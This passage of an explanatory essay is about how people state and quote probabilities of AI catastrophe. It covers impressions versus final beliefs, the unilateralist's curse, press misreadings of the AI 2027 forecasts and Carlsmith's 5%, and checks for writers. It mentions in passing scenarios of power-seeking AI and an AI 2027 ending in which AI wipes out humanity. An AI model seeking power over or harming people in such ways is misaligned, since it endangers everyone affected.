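Another commenter, xccf, thought that people should often follow their impressions when choosing research topics and careers. Suppose ten researchers share a final belief that misaligned AI is 70% likely to be a greater danger than misuse. If they all act on that belief, nobody works on misuse. But if they follow their impressions, and three of them find misuse more worrying, those three will work on it and the group will cover both dangers.

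Xccf also argued that people understand their own views in more detail than other people's. Someone might start a project because an expert they trust worries about a certain danger, then discover that the expert thinks the project is useless. People are also more motivated by work that makes sense to them.

Aird agreed about detail and motivation but did not accept that a community should divide up its work by impressions. People have different skills, so a researcher may do the most good on a problem that someone else considers more important. A community with a shared belief can also spread its efforts deliberately. This seems right, because the ten researchers could assign three people to misuse even if none of them thought it was the greater danger. They would only need to think that a 30% chance justified some work and that the first few people would achieve the most.

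However, as xccf pointed out, they can only do this if they know what everyone else is working on. If nobody knows, letting people follow their impressions is a crude substitute for planning. Xccf suggested paying attention to incentives, because someone who offers a job or a grant may have noticed that too few people are doing that work.

These arguments apply much less to public policy. Different people can choose careers based on different views, and a bad choice mostly hurts the person who made it. A law covers everyone, and a government can't spread its risk by letting each official follow a personal impression.

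Acting alone is especially risky when one person's decision affects everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases in which any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead with a project. If each follows their own judgement, the project will happen more often than it should, because one overly optimistic person is enough. Suppose ten companies could each release a dangerous AI system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

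Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that they themselves admit the historical record does not support the principle. That is a good reason not to apply it to every unusual project, but a weaker reason to ignore other people's judgement when a mistake could be permanent, since most past projects did not carry that risk.

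Policymakers can collect independent impressions first and then act on a combined belief. Similarly, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges would not follow their elders. Some courts still do this, including those of the US Navy.

The choice of number often doesn't affect the decision. If Ruth would change careers to work on AI safety at any risk above 5%, she should do so on either of her numbers. But suppose she becomes a regulator and has to vote on an expensive rule that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 15%. Her impression of 30% is above that threshold, but her final belief is below it, so she should vote against the rule. She can still publish the argument behind her 30% so that others can look for the mistake or change their minds.

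### A format for reporting an estimate

Ruth could report her whole estimate as follows. The details of whom she consulted are invented, like the rest of her example.

| Item | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, including through deliberate misuse |
| Deadline and conditions | By 2100, allowing for new laws and deliberate slowdowns |
| Date of estimate | 5 December 2026 |
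| Model output | 20%, from three premises at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, using only her own inputs |
| Adjustment for model error | Up to 30%, from 60% trust in the argument and a 45% risk if it is unsound |
| Independent impression | 30% |
| Adjustment for other people's views | Down to 10%, from averaging her log-odds equally with a typical opinion of 3% |
| Whose views she weighed | Six specialists who answered separately, and nine superforecasters who had discussed the question together |
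| Final credence | 10% |

A reader who thinks Ruth deferred too much could give the 3% a quarter of the weight instead of half, which would put her final credence at about 18%. The entry listing whose views she weighed also includes a warning that the nine superforecasters may have influenced one another.

In conversation, Ruth could say "10%, or 30% before I allow for what other people think". People who haven't worked out their own estimate can say so too. Clarke suggests, for example, that they name the person they defer to or admit that they don't know whom to trust. *Tools for deferring gracefully* advises people to say when they might be deferring and not to pretend they have worked everything out themselves. Chloe could have told Maya, "20%, but that's Leo's number."

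## Quoting another person's figure

Chloe can ask Leo how he reached his 20%, but most people who quote a probability of AI catastrophe have only a published number. Suppose a newspaper finds Ruth's three premises and reports that she believes the chance of catastrophe is 20%. This misstates her view, because her final belief is 10%, and it leaves out her doubt that the argument covers every route to disaster. If she later adds to her model the chance that a small group seizes power, its output rises from 20% to 24%. The newspaper could then report that she has become more worried, although she took that possibility into account from the start and still believes 10%.

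### The *AI 2027* coverage of January 2026

Several newspapers made these mistakes in January 2026, after the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind its *AI 2027* scenario. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had originally considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to automate coding, with superintelligence following later that year. According to the article, the new model forecast automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The article called this "about a three-year delay", but the date for superintelligence had moved back seven years. The three years may refer to automated coding, which the group said its new model forecast three to five years later than the old one.

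The two dates were also different kinds of estimate. The 2027 date was a mode, the single most likely year, while the 2034 date came from running the new model once with every input set to its median. Even without a new model, switching from a mode to a median can look like a delay. A forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spread the other 45% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, the year her cumulative probability passes 50%. If a newspaper quoted the mode in April and the median in December, she would seem to have pushed her forecast back three years even though it had not changed.

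She would also never have been confident about 2027, since she gave it only a one in five chance. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied it was confident about that year. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The newspapers also confused the authors with one another. The group's website lets visitors run the model with different inputs, and at first it displayed the results for Lifland's inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all implied that these results were Kokotajlo's view. That criticism is only partly fair to the Independent, which credited 2034 to the model and separately quoted Kokotajlo's own estimate of "around 2030". However, it presented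 his words as an explanation of the new model's dates, when he had written them about his own beliefs in November, before the group published the model. The quotation also included the sentence "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which should have warned readers not to treat 2027 as the group's earlier median.

The 2034 date was not Lifland's final belief either. In January 2026 his median for AGI was January 2035. The group defines AGI as AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task. Superintelligence is more advanced than that, so his median for it could not have been earlier than January 2035.

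Other outlets attributed the new dates more directly to the authors. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) presented 2034 as Kokotajlo's revised outlook. TechCentral.ie wrote that Kokotajlo and his colleagues "now expect" AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. Lifland did expect this, but Kokotajlo's median was still late 2029.

These articles did not tell readers how little the authors trusted the number. The AI Futures Project had warned that only some of the model's inputs came from data and that the rest were "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo did not trust the model very much on when AI would automate coding, and he trusted it even less on how quickly AI would improve after that. The date for superintelligence depends on both, so the newspapers had chosen one of the model's least reliable results. Lifland still gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding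 by mid-2027, so he had not ruled out the early date in the scenario.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. But Kokotajlo had already given the end of 2029 in August and 2030 in November, so most of his change came before the new model. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they exaggerated the change and linked it to the wrong event.

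Some headlines turned this into news about human extinction. The Guardian's was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc's began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The new model forecasts AI's capabilities, not whether or when it will kill anyone. Even in the original scenario, AI wipes out humanity in only one of the possible endings, around 2030.

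The Independent's headline also changed the meaning of a quotation by leaving out a condition. The expert quoted was Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who disagrees with the *AI 2027* timeline. He said AI could be the "last technology humanity ever builds" if people don't work out how to make it safe, and he called the likelihood of this an open question.

On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction. The group said that journalists should not have compared the old most likely year with the new model's result, but it accepted part of the blame because it had made the mistake easy by not prominently displaying its old medians or its new most likely year. The website had already stated whose inputs it was using, but the group still changed the default to Kokotajlo's. It also added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

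The scenario's title made confusion likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group wanted to write a scenario that followed events all the way through, which is hard to do without choosing dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began the first draft in January 2024, but had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Most people who hear the title never see the launch post's subtitle or the explanation in the foreword.

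One reader of the correction suggested that the group use a fixed vocabulary for degrees of likelihood, as intelligence analysts sometimes do. That might have weakened the impression that the authors were sure of 2027, but a journalist still would not have known from it whether a date was a mode or a median, or whether it came from a model or a person.

In April the AI Futures Project announced that its authors' medians for AGI had moved earlier by about a year and a half, and in August it reported a much smaller move in the same direction. A person who remembered only the January headlines would have thought that the forecasts were still moving later.

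### How people have cited Carlsmith's 5%

People still quote Carlsmith's 5%, although he replaced it in May 2022. He put the revision in the report's abstract, directly after the 5%.

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith multiplied six of his own rough credences and gave the product, 5%, as his overall estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI. It was reasonable then to call the 5% his estimate, but he has since raised his estimate to more than 10%. People can still use the 5% to study the argument, because it is the correct product of the original inputs, but they should not present it as what he believes now.

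The LessWrong summary *AI probability trees* warns that Carlsmith no longer fully endorses his original inputs. When Carlsmith compared his estimates with those of the Good Judgment superforecasters, he needed the old figure because they had judged the same six premises.

Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 5% without the revision, in a table of forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and elsewhere. It appears in the row for human extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000. Carlsmith's estimate also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so his probability of extinction could be well below 5%. Hadshar explains in a footnote that the figure is for existential catastrophe, but anyone who copies only the number will lose that information.

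The same row contains several kinds of number. Next to the 5% are a forecast from the website Metaculus and two figures from the Future Fund, the grant-maker whose contest Bates entered. One of those, 1.4%, comes from a threshold for winning a prize, so it may not be anyone's estimate of the risk. Hadshar also adjusted both Future Fund figures to a 2070 deadline by assuming that the probability of AGI rises steadily between 2043 and 2100. All of this is in the footnotes. An average of the row would combine a model's output, a crowd forecast and a figure based on a prize threshold.

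Treating the 5% as a plain statement of belief also leads people to look for the wrong explanations. In the comments under Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a reader suggested that social pressure had kept Carlsmith's estimate low, and found it suspicious that he later revised it in the same direction as the general mood.

Social pressure could have influenced the inputs, though Carlsmith himself worried that his friends and colleagues had made him too pessimistic. The timing of the revision is also weak evidence of conformity. He got the 5% by multiplying the probabilities of his premises and the new figure by judging the situation as a whole, so some of the increase may come from the change of method. As with *AI 2027*, comparing two different kinds of number can make a change of mind look larger than it was.

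The press has also quoted such figures well. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that he agreed. AfroTech quoted Hubinger's estimate in full: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

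A reader can tell from this whose belief it is, what it is about and when the period ends. Fortune (2026) paraphrased the estimate and also kept its time limit. The limit matters because Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade and Hubinger's was about 2036, and a careless writer could have attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's date. Hubinger did not say how much he had deferred to other people, so nobody should call his figure an independent impression.

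Hubinger and Carlsmith have both said "more than 10%", but this does not mean they agree. Hubinger's figure is for AI killing everyone within about ten years, while Carlsmith's is for AI catastrophes by 2070, including those that people survive. Someone who thinks the first event is more than 10% likely should usually give the second a higher probability.

### Whether governments should use these figures at all

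Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, think these numbers are unfit for policy even when quoted accurately. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three possible grounds for a probability. The first is a record of similar events, such as the accident records insurers use to price car insurance. The second is a precise theory, like the rules that let a poker player calculate the chance of drawing a card. They argue that neither exists for AI catastrophe, which leaves only the third, personal judgement. Nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events this rare, so Narayanan and Kapoor see the resulting numbers as feelings expressed with false precision.

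They also argue that when a democratic government restricts people's freedom, it owes those people reasons they can examine, and that "an expert feels that the risk is 10%" is not such a reason.

Their objection applies to both model outputs and final beliefs. Carlsmith's inputs are personal judgements, so their product is one too, although the exact arithmetic can make it look as if it rests on a theory. Final beliefs are even harder for the public to examine, because they may include deference and intuitions that nobody has written down. But the objection is weaker against the argument behind a model output than against the number, because citizens can inspect six premises, and a government could publish them and say which ones it accepts.

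Some people who worry about AI agree that these estimates are weak. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed several prominent people's estimates and included a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that such figures are guesses.

The best reply is that governments have to act on some judgement of the risk, even if they never put a number on it. A government that rejects an expensive safety law because catastrophe seems far-fetched is assuming a low probability, which is no better founded than a high one. Stating the number at least lets others challenge it.

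A rough number can be enough for some decisions. Suppose a cheap rule would be worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe this century were above 0.1%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the median sceptic gave 0.12% and the median concerned participant gave 20%. Both would support the rule, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 150. If a much more expensive rule were worthwhile only above 15%, the two would disagree, and there would be no reliable way to tell who was right.

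Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply, since they recommend policies that would be useful across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) repeats the objection and argues for making society more resilient to whatever AI does. It adds that the effects of policies are also very uncertain. A law intended to reduce the risk might increase it, so even a perfectly reliable estimate of 10% would not show that the law was worth passing.

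The remaining disagreement is about costly restrictions, where their objection is strongest. They think advocates of such restrictions should have to justify them with better evidence than anyone has now. Someone who thinks a mistake could be permanent may answer that waiting for better evidence is also risky. More careful probabilities will not settle this, because the disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of proof.

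### Checks before quoting a figure

A writer should first find where the author published the number, because tables and news stories often omit the deadline, the exact event or the conditions. If the original is an interactive model, the writer should also record whose inputs it used and on what date, because the page may later show a different figure.

The writer should next find out how the author produced the number. If it came from multiplying premises or running a simulation, it is a model output, and "calculated" is a safer verb than "believes". If the author judged it directly, the writer should check whether the author says it takes other people's opinions into account. If the source does not make clear what kind of figure it is, the writer can avoid guessing by reporting that the author "gave a figure of 10%". For a forecast of when something will happen, the writer should also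 check whether the date is a mode or a median.

Authors often put their adjustments away from the headline number, such as in a footnote, a separate column or a later post. A writer should look for these adjustments and search for revisions under the author's name as well as the work's title. Anyone claiming that an author has changed their mind needs two numbers of the same kind, about the same event and from the same person.

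The sentence that cites the figure should then state what kind of number it is. This one does not:

> Joseph Carlsmith believes there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

It presents an old model output as a current belief, leaves out the deadline, and replaces existential catastrophe with extinction. A corrected version is:

> In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six premises to get a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

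If there is no room for the calculation, the writer can leave out the 5% and write that "in May 2022 Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%".
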